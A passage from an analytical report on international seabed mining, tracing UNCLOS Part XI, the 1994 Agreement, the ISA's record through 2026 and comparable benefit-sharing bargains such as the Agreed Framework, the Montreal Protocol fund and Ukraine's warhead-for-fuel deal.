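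Finally, a conference would review the system 15 years after commercial production began. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the states in the convention could adopt changes, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. This largely settled, in the majority's favour, the question that Pinto and Kissinger had left open.

### Why Washington refused

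In January 1982, after a long review, the new American president, Ronald Reagan, called most of the draft treaty acceptable and set conditions for the rest. In *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*, Reagan (1982) asked for assured access to the minerals and a role in decision-making that reflected each state's interests and contributions. He wanted no compulsory transfer of private technology and no amendments without the consent of the states they would bind.

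Industrial states were divided over the convention, which the conference adopted on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, the last three for reasons mostly unrelated to the seabed plan. *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, notes that most of industrial Western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. Canada, a major nickel exporter, had its own reasons to favour a production ceiling.

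On 9 July Reagan (1982) announced that the United States would not sign the treaty. He objected to rules that would deter mining and to the lack of assured access for future miners. He also repeated his objections on technology, decision-making and amendments. He said the countries that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's output. But he conceded that metal markets did not justify commercial mining and that nobody could tell when they would.

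The United States would therefore have lost very little by holding back from mining in 1982. Its main objections concerned who would control a future industry. *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, another Heritage Foundation study, objected that a state's chance of getting a site would depend on its influence in an assembly where each country had one vote. Gromyko had opposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1947 for much the same reason, since the Soviet Union expected to be in the minority.

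Some evidence suggests that better mining terms would not have persuaded Reagan to sign the convention. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary entry of 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* argues the opposite, citing his public statements, which criticised only the seabed rules, and a 1983 policy that adopted the rest of the convention as American practice. The diary entry is better evidence of what he privately intended that summer, but it is a single line and gives no reason.

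The 1983 policy also exposed a weakness in the package. Poorer states had expected the naval powers to accept Part XI in exchange for passage through straits. But once the conference had written the navigation rules, the United States treated them as customary law that applied to everyone, and used them without joining the convention. It therefore had much less to gain by signing.

The United States had also prepared an alternative. In *The Politics of Manganese Nodules*, Congressman John Murphy had argued that national mining legislation was consistent with international law and would spur on the negotiations. Congress passed such a law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in June 1980, under President Jimmy Carter. It let the government license American companies and recognise licences issued by other countries with similar laws. The Act claimed no sovereignty over the seabed and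 allowed no commercial mining before 1988, which left time for a treaty.

The 1980 act even had its own form of benefit sharing, a tax paid into a fund that would be shared with other countries if the United States joined a treaty. The tax came to 0.75 percent of the value of the metals. On $500 million of metal, that is $3.75 million, compared with the $25 million our consortium would have owed the ISA.

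Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and others passed similar laws. In 1984 eight industrial states agreed not to license sites that overlapped with one another's, which was close to what Kissinger had threatened in 1976. France and Japan kept both options open by also signing the convention, and they later registered sites under it. American regulators licensed four consortia to explore in 1984, but none went on to commercial mining because metal prices were low and title to the sites was disputed.

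### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries, and it was due to take effect on 16 November 1994. Without changes, the ISA would have had very few members able to pay for it or to mine anything. Industrial states also disliked the prospect of a seabed regime in which they had no say.

Negotiators had been trying to resolve the dispute since 1990 in informal consultations under the United Nations secretary-general (International Seabed Authority, 2022). These consultations led to the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (United Nations, 1994), which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Although the agreement formally sets out how states will "implement" Part XI, it overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict and provides that several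 Part XI provisions "shall not apply".

The duty to sell technology was one reason industrial states rejected the plan. The International Seabed Authority's (ISA) *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the old and new rules together. Under the new rules, the Enterprise and developing countries must look for equipment on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the ISA may ask mining companies and their governments to help them get it on commercial terms that protect intellectual property. The new rules keep the general promise to encourage technology transfer.

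The Enterprise still existed in law, but the ISA's secretariat would perform its functions until it was ready to mine. Its first mining would have to be through joint ventures, and governments no longer had to finance its first mine. A company that gave up a reserved site would get the first chance to form a joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise had not applied to mine the site within 15 years, the company could apply for it.

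The Agreement abolished the production ceiling and replaced it with market principles and limits on subsidies. Exporters hurt by seabed mining could instead seek help from an assistance fund. The Agreement also dropped the detailed schedule of payments, including the $1 million a year due before mining began, and halved the application fee for exploration to $250,000. The ISA would set royalties later, within the range that miners paid on land.

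The industrial states got most of what they had asked for on control. Three-quarters of the members could no longer impose a new mining system after a review. The United States, as the country with the largest economy, was guaranteed a seat on the ISA's 36-member Council if it joined. The Council would also vote in groups, called chambers, and a majority within any one group could block a decision. The group of large consumers has four members, so three of them can block a decision.

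Companies that had explored under national laws also received protection. The ISA would treat a company as financially and technically qualified if its government certified that the company had spent at least $30 million, and would give it terms as good as those of investors who had registered under the convention. This allowed the American consortia and their partners to enter the system without starting again.

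### Why poorer states agreed

Some of the reasons appear in the preamble to the United Nations text, which refers to "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches" and to the wish for universal participation. By 1994 the Soviet Union had dissolved and many developing countries were selling off their own state companies, so an international mining company with compulsory access to private technology had fewer defenders.

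Metal prices mattered at least as much. The Agreement mentions the "prolonged delay" in commercial mining, and nobody could say when mining would begin. Poorer states were giving up strong rights to an income that might not arrive for decades. Without industrial members, the ISA would have had little prospect of any income. The rest of the convention, including the 200-mile zones, was already valuable to coastal states, and wider membership would make those rights more secure.

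The procedure made the Agreement easy to join. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign the new text and become bound a year later, unless it objected in writing. Any state that joined the convention afterwards accepted the Agreement automatically. To prevent the industrial states from winning these changes and then staying away, the Agreement could not take full effect until at least five developed countries with early mining investments had joined. It took full effect in July 1996, and France, Japan, Russia and Britain had joined the convention by the end of 1997.

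### Rescue or retreat?

Defenders of the Agreement say that it saved the regime. They argue that the choice in 1994 was between a modest system that included most of the countries able to mine and a generous one that those countries would ignore. The Agreement kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits. Membership has since reached 169 states and the European Union, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it can mine wherever it likes.

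Critics reply that the Agreement kept the principle but removed most of the means to carry it out. The 1982 text would have given poorer states a funded mining company, a right to buy technology and eventually the votes to change the system. After 1994 they had reserved sites that most of them could not afford to mine, and a share of royalties at a rate the ISA had yet to set. This licensing and royalty system fell short of the "revolution in international relations" that Elisabeth Mann Borgese, in her introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), had said his idea might start.

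Both descriptions of the text are accurate, and the disagreement is about what would have happened without it. The record of the 1980s supports the defenders, because poorer states had held to the stronger terms for twelve years and received neither money nor technology. But those states may have settled too early. If metal prices had risen sharply in the 1990s, companies would have needed secure titles, and their governments might have offered more to get them.

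The United States had pressed hardest for the concessions. It signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998, but it has not joined the convention because the Senate has never approved it.

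## What has the seabed regime delivered since 1994?

The ISA has never collected a mining royalty, because nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially. It has approved exploration and set sites aside for poorer countries, and its contractors have trained some of those countries' scientists. Demand for the nickel and cobalt in batteries has revived interest in nodules, and the United States has begun processing applications to mine without the ISA's permission.

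### Contracts, fees and training

An exploration contract gives its holder the exclusive right to survey a site for 15 years, but not to mine it. Thirty contracts were in force in January 2025, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Secretary-General* (2025). Nineteen covered nodules, seven covered sulphide ores that form around hot vents, and four covered metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains. The Authority's *Exploration Contracts* shows that many holders are governments or state bodies. Three Chinese organisations hold five contracts between them, the most of any country.

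Developing countries have made some use of the reserved sites. Jamaica sponsors a company whose Pacific area combines parts contributed by a British company, the South Korean government and an intergovernmental consortium, as Kallanish reported. A sponsoring state vouches for a company and has to supervise it. Few of these states could pay for a mine themselves, though. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two companies, NORI and TOML, that belong to the Canadian firm The Metals Company. A mine on one of their sites might bring the islands fees and some jobs, but most of the profit would probably go to foreign shareholders.

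The contracts bring in a little money. The International Seabed Authority (2025) approved a yearly charge of $100,000 per contract from January 2027, so 30 contracts would yield $3 million a year. The Authority's budget for 2027 and 2028 averages about $15.4 million a year, and member states have to cover most of the difference, so the seabed regime has so far cost them money.

The poorest members owe very little. Cambodia, which joined in February 2026, owed $953 for that year, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). Even so, 49 members were at least two years behind with their payments in June 2026. A voluntary fund that helps experts from developing countries attend two of the ISA's committees was overdrawn by $115,418.

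Training is the most tangible benefit so far. Every contractor has to offer training to people from developing countries, but the numbers can be small. Germany's geological institute is offering four places at sea for 2027, according to the International Seabed Authority's *BGR (PMN) At-Sea Training Programme 2027* (2026). At the ISA's latest session, in July 2026, the African Group of member states asked for a study of who benefits from such training and whether it strengthens institutions in trainees' home countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026).

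The Enterprise, the ISA's own mining company, still has no mine. It has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, who studies metal markets, looks for possible partners and takes part in negotiations. Its combined budget for 2027 and 2028 is $794,500, about one five-hundredth of Kissinger's lowest estimate, in 1976, of what its first mine would cost.

### What would a royalty be worth?

ISA members have debated several ways to charge for mining. The simplest is a fixed percentage of the metal's value, which is easy to check but must be paid even when a mine loses money. A rate that starts low and rises after a few years gives investors time to recover their costs. Members could also tie the rate to metal prices or add a share of the profits. Either would bring in more during a boom, though a company can hide profits by inflating its costs.

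*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) estimates what each country might receive if six mines opened by the early 2030s. Greenpeace, which campaigns for a moratorium, commissioned the study, but the revenue figures come from a model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the ISA. In that model, mining companies keep 98 percent of the revenue at first and 94 percent later.

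In the later figures, the companies' 94 percent comes to $12.1 billion a year in 2018 dollars, so total revenue is about $12.9 billion, or $2.1 billion for each of the six mines. The ISA's 6 percent is about $772 million a year, or $129 million per mine. Under a formula proposed to the ISA in 2025, the average African country would receive 0.49 percent of the royalties, about $3.8 million a year.

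The study's own estimates for that country are lower, at $1.8 million a year from 2031 to 2035 and $3.4 million a year from 2036 to 2056. The later figure is 12 cents per person a year for a country of 28 million people, roughly the African average today. The average Pacific island state would receive $468,000 a year in the later period, and Brazil would receive $23.6 million.

The African Group has long complained that the proposed royalties would leave each country with very little, and these figures support that complaint. The rates that states agreed to in 1982 would have been more generous, since a mine would eventually have owed 12 percent of the value of its metals. But the companies would have to pay for ships, machinery and processing out of their 94 percent of the revenue. If the royalty rate were much higher, they might not mine, and countries would then receive no royalties.

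Member states would also receive their share last. Under the current proposals, the ISA would first cover its own running costs, then fund the Enterprise, then help developing countries whose mines on land lost business to seabed mining. That help alone could use up the money. In July 2026 the conservation group Oceans North told delegates about an economic study that estimated losses to mining on land at $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the ISA's likely revenue. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. For these countries, seabed mining could easily do more harm than good, even with a share of the royalties.

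The commission meant to design the compensation does not exist yet, because the ISA's Council could not agree in July on how to elect its members. Governments also disagree about how to share whatever is left. The ISA could pay it directly to states or put it into a "Common Heritage Fund" for research and training. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, warned that applying to a fund could feel very different from receiving money by right.

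### A treaty that starts paying sooner

The high-seas biodiversity treaty, in force since January 2026, covers the genetic material of organisms from international waters. This material might one day lead to valuable drugs or industrial enzymes, but as with nodules in the 1970s, nobody knows how much it will earn or when.

Under this treaty, however, sharing can begin before there is a profitable product. Scientists and companies must announce collecting trips in advance and place samples and genetic data in collections and databases that others can use. Each year, developed countries must also pay into a fund half as much as they contribute to the treaty's budget. Members may later add payments based on sales, by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus, but any state may delay applying that decision to itself for up to four years.

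This removes much of the wait that made the seabed promise so weak, although the early payments will be small if the treaty's budget is small. The treaty has almost no record yet, because its members will not hold their first conference until early 2027. It may show whether rich countries will share early, but it cannot show whether sharing leads to restraint, because it does not require anyone to stop collecting organisms.

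### Nauru sets a deadline

The 1994 Agreement contains a clause meant to prevent indefinite delay. A country whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider an application and can approve it provisionally.

Nauru used this clause in June 2021 on behalf of NORI. The two years passed without the set of rules known as the mining code, and the deadline had little force. Some lawyers thought the ISA could now approve a mine anyway. According to Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, the Council and most member states took the view that it could not do so in practice without rules to protect the environment. No company has obtained a mining contract this way.

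When the July 2026 session ended, delegates had worked through a third revision of the draft code but had not settled payments, liability for damage, environmental limits or inspections. The Council asked its staff for a timetable and will return to the draft in March 2027. Nauru's delegate complained that a process that outlasts its purpose delivers nothing to anyone.

By the end of that session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" on mining. Their main concern is that scientists know too little about life on the deep seabed to predict the damage, some of which could be permanent. France and Germany are among the 46, although public institutes in both countries hold exploration contracts. Nauru replied that the convention provides no basis for a moratorium. China and Japan also want to finish the code.

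### Washington offers another route

In March 2025, shortly before a Council meeting ended, delegates learned that The Metals Company planned to apply under American law for permission to mine. On 24 April President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relied on a 1980 act Congress passed as a stopgap pending a treaty. The order's stated aims include securing a domestic supply of important minerals and relying less on other countries for them.

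The American legal position has changed little since the 1980s. The United States told the ISA in July 2026 that the seabed rules are a contract between the convention's members and do not bind a country that never joined. In its view, non-members still have the freedom of the high seas. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's secretary-general, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

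The Metals Company did not yet have a permit in early December 2026. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, had certified the company's application to explore. Conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on both an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

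Other companies are following. In June 2026, Deep Sea Minerals announced that its application had passed an early check (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). Charles told the ISA that applications made outside the convention overlap with sites reserved for the Enterprise. Delegates put the overlap at about 80,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the 75,000 that a contractor can explore for nodules under the rules in the International Seabed Authority's *Exploration areas*. If American-licensed companies mined the reserved sites, poorer countries would lose part of the one asset that the 1994 Agreement had clearly left them.

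The Trump administration is also promoting mining in American waters, where the ISA has no jurisdiction. In November 2026 it awarded its first exploration leases after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026). Later that month a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). The court relied on the Endangered Species Act, an American law unrelated to the common heritage principle.

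### How the ISA and its members responded

China told the July session that unilateral mining undermined the ISA and that the best response was to finish the code. China has its own interest in this, since its organisations hold the most contracts and need a code before they can mine. Russia urged the United States to join the convention. France said any mining outside the ISA would break international law.

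The members found it harder to agree on what to do. They considered asking an international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whether states must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken from the seabed outside the rules. A ruling that they must could make the metal harder to sell. Many governments liked the idea in principle but objected to the wording or the timing, and the members put off the decision until 2027. Italy also agreed to give up its new seat on the Council if the United States joined.

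The ISA has also had trouble with The Metals Company. In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, and in January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 of them. None admitted a problem. NORI and TOML called the request unlawful and took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these were the first contested cases brought there. On 18 July the Chamber told the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions, but it has not yet ruled on the main dispute. Two days later the Council took up NORI's request to extend its exploration contract, which it approved.

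The Metals Company is therefore using both systems. Greenpeace pointed out in July that the company's ISA contracts keep competitors off the sites while it seeks American permission to mine them. It also said that the company's American application relied on data collected under those contracts. If so, the ISA gave the company years of protected exploration and now has little control over how the company uses the results. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty run a similar risk when they supply a reactor to a country that may later leave the treaty.

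### What has held miners back?

For most of the period since 1994, cost and technical difficulty are enough to explain why nobody mined. In 2011, Papua New Guinea granted a Canadian company, Nautilus Minerals, a lease to mine sulphide ores in the country's national waters, where the ISA has no power. Nautilus ran out of money and collapsed in 2019 without starting commercial production. Its failure suggests that seabed mining was hard to finance even with a government's permission, though one case does not prove that mining nodules would lose money too.

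The lack of a mining code has mattered more since interest in battery metals grew. The head of the ISA's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned. The contractors blamed the missing rules. Their explanation is plausible, since investors have little reason to pay for more surveys if nobody can say when a mine could open or what its operator would owe, but it is also a convenient excuse for a company short of money.

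The effect of environmental concern is difficult to separate from the effect of the regime. Without the ISA, 46 governments could still have refused to license their own companies, but they would have had little influence over anyone else's. Inside the ISA, they can insist on stricter rules before mining starts, which slows every contractor. The regime has probably restrained companies through slow negotiation, and the promise to share the proceeds had little to do with it.

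The Metals Company is the best evidence that the regime restrained anyone. American law had allowed commercial permits since 1988, but the company's subsidiaries took ISA contracts and spent years waiting for the mining code, presumably because they wanted a title that most of the world recognised. Once the US government offered a quicker route, the company took it.

### The four tests

Almost every country has accepted the seabed bargain, though the United States remains the most important exception. As of July 2026, 17 of the ISA's members had not joined the 1994 Agreement.

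The regime has not delivered most of the promised benefits. Poorer countries have received training, some scientific data and access to reserved sites, but no royalties and no working Enterprise. Industrial states have received secure rights to explore, but not the right to mine that they had wanted since the 1970s.

Restraint has held so far, in that no company has mined the international seabed commercially. The American applications could soon end it.

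Little of that restraint came from the promise of shared wealth. The countries due to receive the money had no seabed mines to give up, and high costs would have stopped most companies anyway. Some companies probably waited for the ISA's permission because they wanted a secure title, but that incentive lasts only as long as investors do not trust a title from a single powerful country.

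## Have similar bargains worked elsewhere?

In 1986 President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, and in 1994 the United States promised North Korea reactors and oil. Both bargains went badly. A fund that paid poorer countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals went much better in the 1990s, and an exchange of Ukraine's nuclear warheads for reactor fuel also went much better at first.

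### Reagan offers to share a missile shield

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme aimed at building a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first, then use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 already tightly limited such defences.

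Reagan wanted to calm this fear by sharing the shield. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the guidance he gave his advisers in June 1986. Each side would invite the other to watch its tests, then share any system that worked. Neither would deploy one until they had agreed to cut ballistic missiles, and deployment would keep pace with the cuts.

Reagan's staff did not know how to keep his promise. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, written for a meeting that month, still listed finding "a way to share the benefits" as a task. They also noted that any decision to deploy was several years away, so a later president would have had to keep the promise.

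Jay Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, had suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the space-based defences. National security adviser John Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that an official study had found joint control unsuitable. Depending on the details, the Soviet Union might secretly disable the system or learn how to get missiles past it. Sharing a defence can weaken it, much as sharing a reactor can help the recipient build a bomb.

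In Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered international control after the war.

Gorbachev said he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. According to the State Department record, he complained that the Americans would not give his country "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said that sharing advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and that it would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not go to others.

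Gorbachev sensibly judged a distant promise by how the United States already treated his country. Poindexter's memorandum supports him, because one of its conditions for any sharing scheme was that it fit the American policy on technology transfer that Gorbachev was complaining about.

The next morning Reagan gave a better reason to believe him, saying that the United States would share out of self-interest, since a technology that everyone had would not threaten anyone. But the proposal he read out that afternoon, which he called his final effort, did not mention sharing. It would have eliminated all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 and then left each side free to deploy defences. According to the State Department record, he said in discussion only that the United States would make its system available if the Soviet side wanted it.

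The talks collapsed over where the United States could test SDI components. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev says that Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space while both sides were disarming.

Gorbachev was prepared to scrap all Soviet strategic nuclear weapons within ten years, but he wanted American restraint in return. A share in the shield had little value to him because he planned to counter it by other means rather than build his own. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, without an agreement to share defences. The United States never built the space-based shield, so nobody found out whether a later president would have shared it.

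### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material. By spring 1994, its technicians were removing used fuel, which contained plutonium, from a small reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) reports that the Clinton administration planned an air attack on the site, although officials expected it to start a full-scale war. The crisis eased in June, when former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the country's nuclear program.

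Under the Agreed Framework, a step-by-step exchange signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea would immediately stop running the Yongbyon reactor and its reprocessing plant, and halt work on two larger reactors. Pollack estimates that those two could have produced about 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors are less suited to making bomb material and need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import.

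North Korea would also get 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that until the first new reactor was ready. In a power station of ordinary efficiency, 500,000 tons a year could generate about 220 megawatts around the clock. The three reactors covered by the freeze would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts, so the oil roughly replaced what North Korea was giving up. The new reactors were the main reward, since they would generate about nine times as much power as the oil.

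Inspectors would get full access only after a large part of the first new reactor was complete. North Korea then had to account for its past plutonium production before receiving the key nuclear components. The used fuel would leave the country as those components arrived, and North Korea would dismantle its old plants before the second reactor was finished. Each side could hold something back until the other had acted, but the most important steps were years away.

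President Bill Clinton gave Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, a letter promising to use "the full powers of my office" to get the project built. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would seek to have the United States provide the reactors itself, subject to Congress's approval. Clinton could not promise how Congress would vote or what the next president would do.

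### Late reactors and a secret programme

The reactors were due in 2003. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build them and deliver the oil. Diamond reported in *KEDO Resolves Cost-Sharing For North Korean Reactor Project* that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion and that KEDO's board had agreed how to split the bill. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the construction.

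The oil was also expensive. The Congressional Research Service (2002) found that its annual cost had risen from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, and that Washington had trouble finding the money each year.

KEDO did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* estimates that the reactor could not have run before 2008 and lists North Korea's 1998 missile test as the most notable cause of delay. The Congressional Research Service expected the two reactors to be finished well after 2010.

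Meanwhile, North Korea was pursuing a second route to the bomb. In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that it had a secret programme to enrich uranium, probably begun in the late 1990s. The CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating but could eventually make enough material for two or more weapons a year.

The American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about their nuclear programme in October 2002. In *North Korean Nuclear Program*, Boucher (2002) announced for the State Department that they had acknowledged it. The Arms Control Association says that North Korea first denied having done so.

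President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had kept its side of the Agreed Framework and North Korea had not. He had a strong case on enrichment, because North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The promised reactors were years late and Washington had kept many of its sanctions, so his claim about the American side was much weaker.

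North Korea answered with an article-by-article accusation, which the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis* reprints. Its foreign ministry complained that after eight years of the freeze, KEDO had only prepared the reactor site, and that North Korea would lose 1,000 megawatts in 2003 and 2,000 in 2004. The ministry also said that Bush had called the country part of an "axis of evil" and made it a target for nuclear attack, despite an American promise of assurances against one. It insisted that inspections were not yet due.

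North Korea exaggerated some of this. The agreement's text in "The World and Japan" Database (1994) gives 2003 only as a "target date", and American officials had said several times that they did not intend to invade. But North Korea was right that the reactors it had been promised were far behind schedule, and that the agreement did not yet require full inspections.

KEDO stopped delivering oil after the November 2002 shipment. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended the reactor project in December 2003 and ended it on 31 May 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test four months later.

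Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010. In *Hinge Points*, he and Serbin argue that North Korea's leaders pursued both diplomacy and weapons as insurance, and were willing to slow the weapons work when diplomacy went well. They reject the common American view that North Korean cheating alone explains the failure. On their view, Washington should have compared the danger of an unfinished enrichment plant with the danger of releasing plutonium already under inspection.

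That criticism is persuasive, at least about which risk was more urgent. The used fuel in storage held enough plutonium for several bombs, whereas the enrichment plant was years from producing any enriched uranium. Some officials wanted to end the deal anyway. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

While it lasted, the Agreed Framework did restrain North Korea's plutonium programme. The Arms Control Association cites Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, who thought North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the agreement. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the country had no weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008 and about 45 in 2020. North Korea partially restrained its programme for about eight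 years in return for oil, but the promise of reactors did not persuade it to give up its other route to a bomb.

### Paying to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs, while developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten more years.

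China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty promised developing countries help with finance and with substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but it named no sum, much like the promise of peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and India said that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay poorer ones for the extra cost of avoiding more.

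China and India's position mattered because of their size. If each had used 0.3 kilograms per person in 1990, together they would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a factory had to buy new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, for example, the fund would cover the extra expense. The members set a budget of $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The White House had at first opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change.

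India and China also wanted protection in case the money did not arrive. Under the London text, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" finance and the transfer of technology. A country that had done what it could without enough help could notify the other members, who had to consider how to respond before starting any proceedings against it. Developed and developing countries had equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and neither group could outvote the other.

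China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts. China shut all but one of its remaining CFC plants in July 2007, and India stopped making CFCs for general use in August 2008. Both were ahead of the 2010 deadline for developing countries. Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol originally covered.

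Indian companies complained that Western firms asked too much for the technology to make newer refrigerants, or would not license it at all. Restraint slipped after the main payments ended. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

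China and India had other reasons to join. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it and threatened to restrict trade in products containing them, which would have hurt a country that hoped to export refrigerators. Even so, their case is unusually good evidence that benefits changed a decision, because both governments stayed out when the offer was vague, said what they wanted, and joined once other countries had largely provided it.

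The donors also had a lasting reason to pay. CFCs made in China would have thinned the ozone layer over Europe and North America, so a donor that cut off the money would have harmed its own people. Reagan's successors would have had no such reason to share missile defenses with Moscow.

### Warheads for fuel in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest stock in the world. Ukraine had custody of the weapons and could probably have stopped Russia from firing them, but it could not launch them itself because Moscow held the launch codes.

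Ukraine had rocket factories and skilled engineers, and some specialists thought it could eventually have gained control of the warheads. But it would still have needed plants to maintain and replace the warheads, and its economy was collapsing. Many Russian politicians did not accept Ukraine's borders, which gave it a serious reason to want a deterrent.

Ukraine promised in 1992 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it wanted compensation for the uranium in them and some protection from Russia. In November 1993 its parliament attached conditions to the disarmament agreement and claimed that the agreement covered only 42 percent of the warheads.

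The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a more detailed deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to cover the costs. The warheads were themselves a source of part of the wealth, because Russia could dilute their highly enriched uranium into more reactor fuel.

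The fuel was valuable to Ukraine, which got about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and depended on Russia for fuel. Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debts. The United States promised at least $175 million to help dismantle the missiles and their silos, and soon raised its total aid for disarmament and the economy to about $700 million.

Ukraine began shipping warheads in March 1994, and parliament withdrew its conditions. The last warheads left on 1 June 1996. Russia delivered fuel as the shipments continued, so either country could have stopped if the other had failed to deliver.

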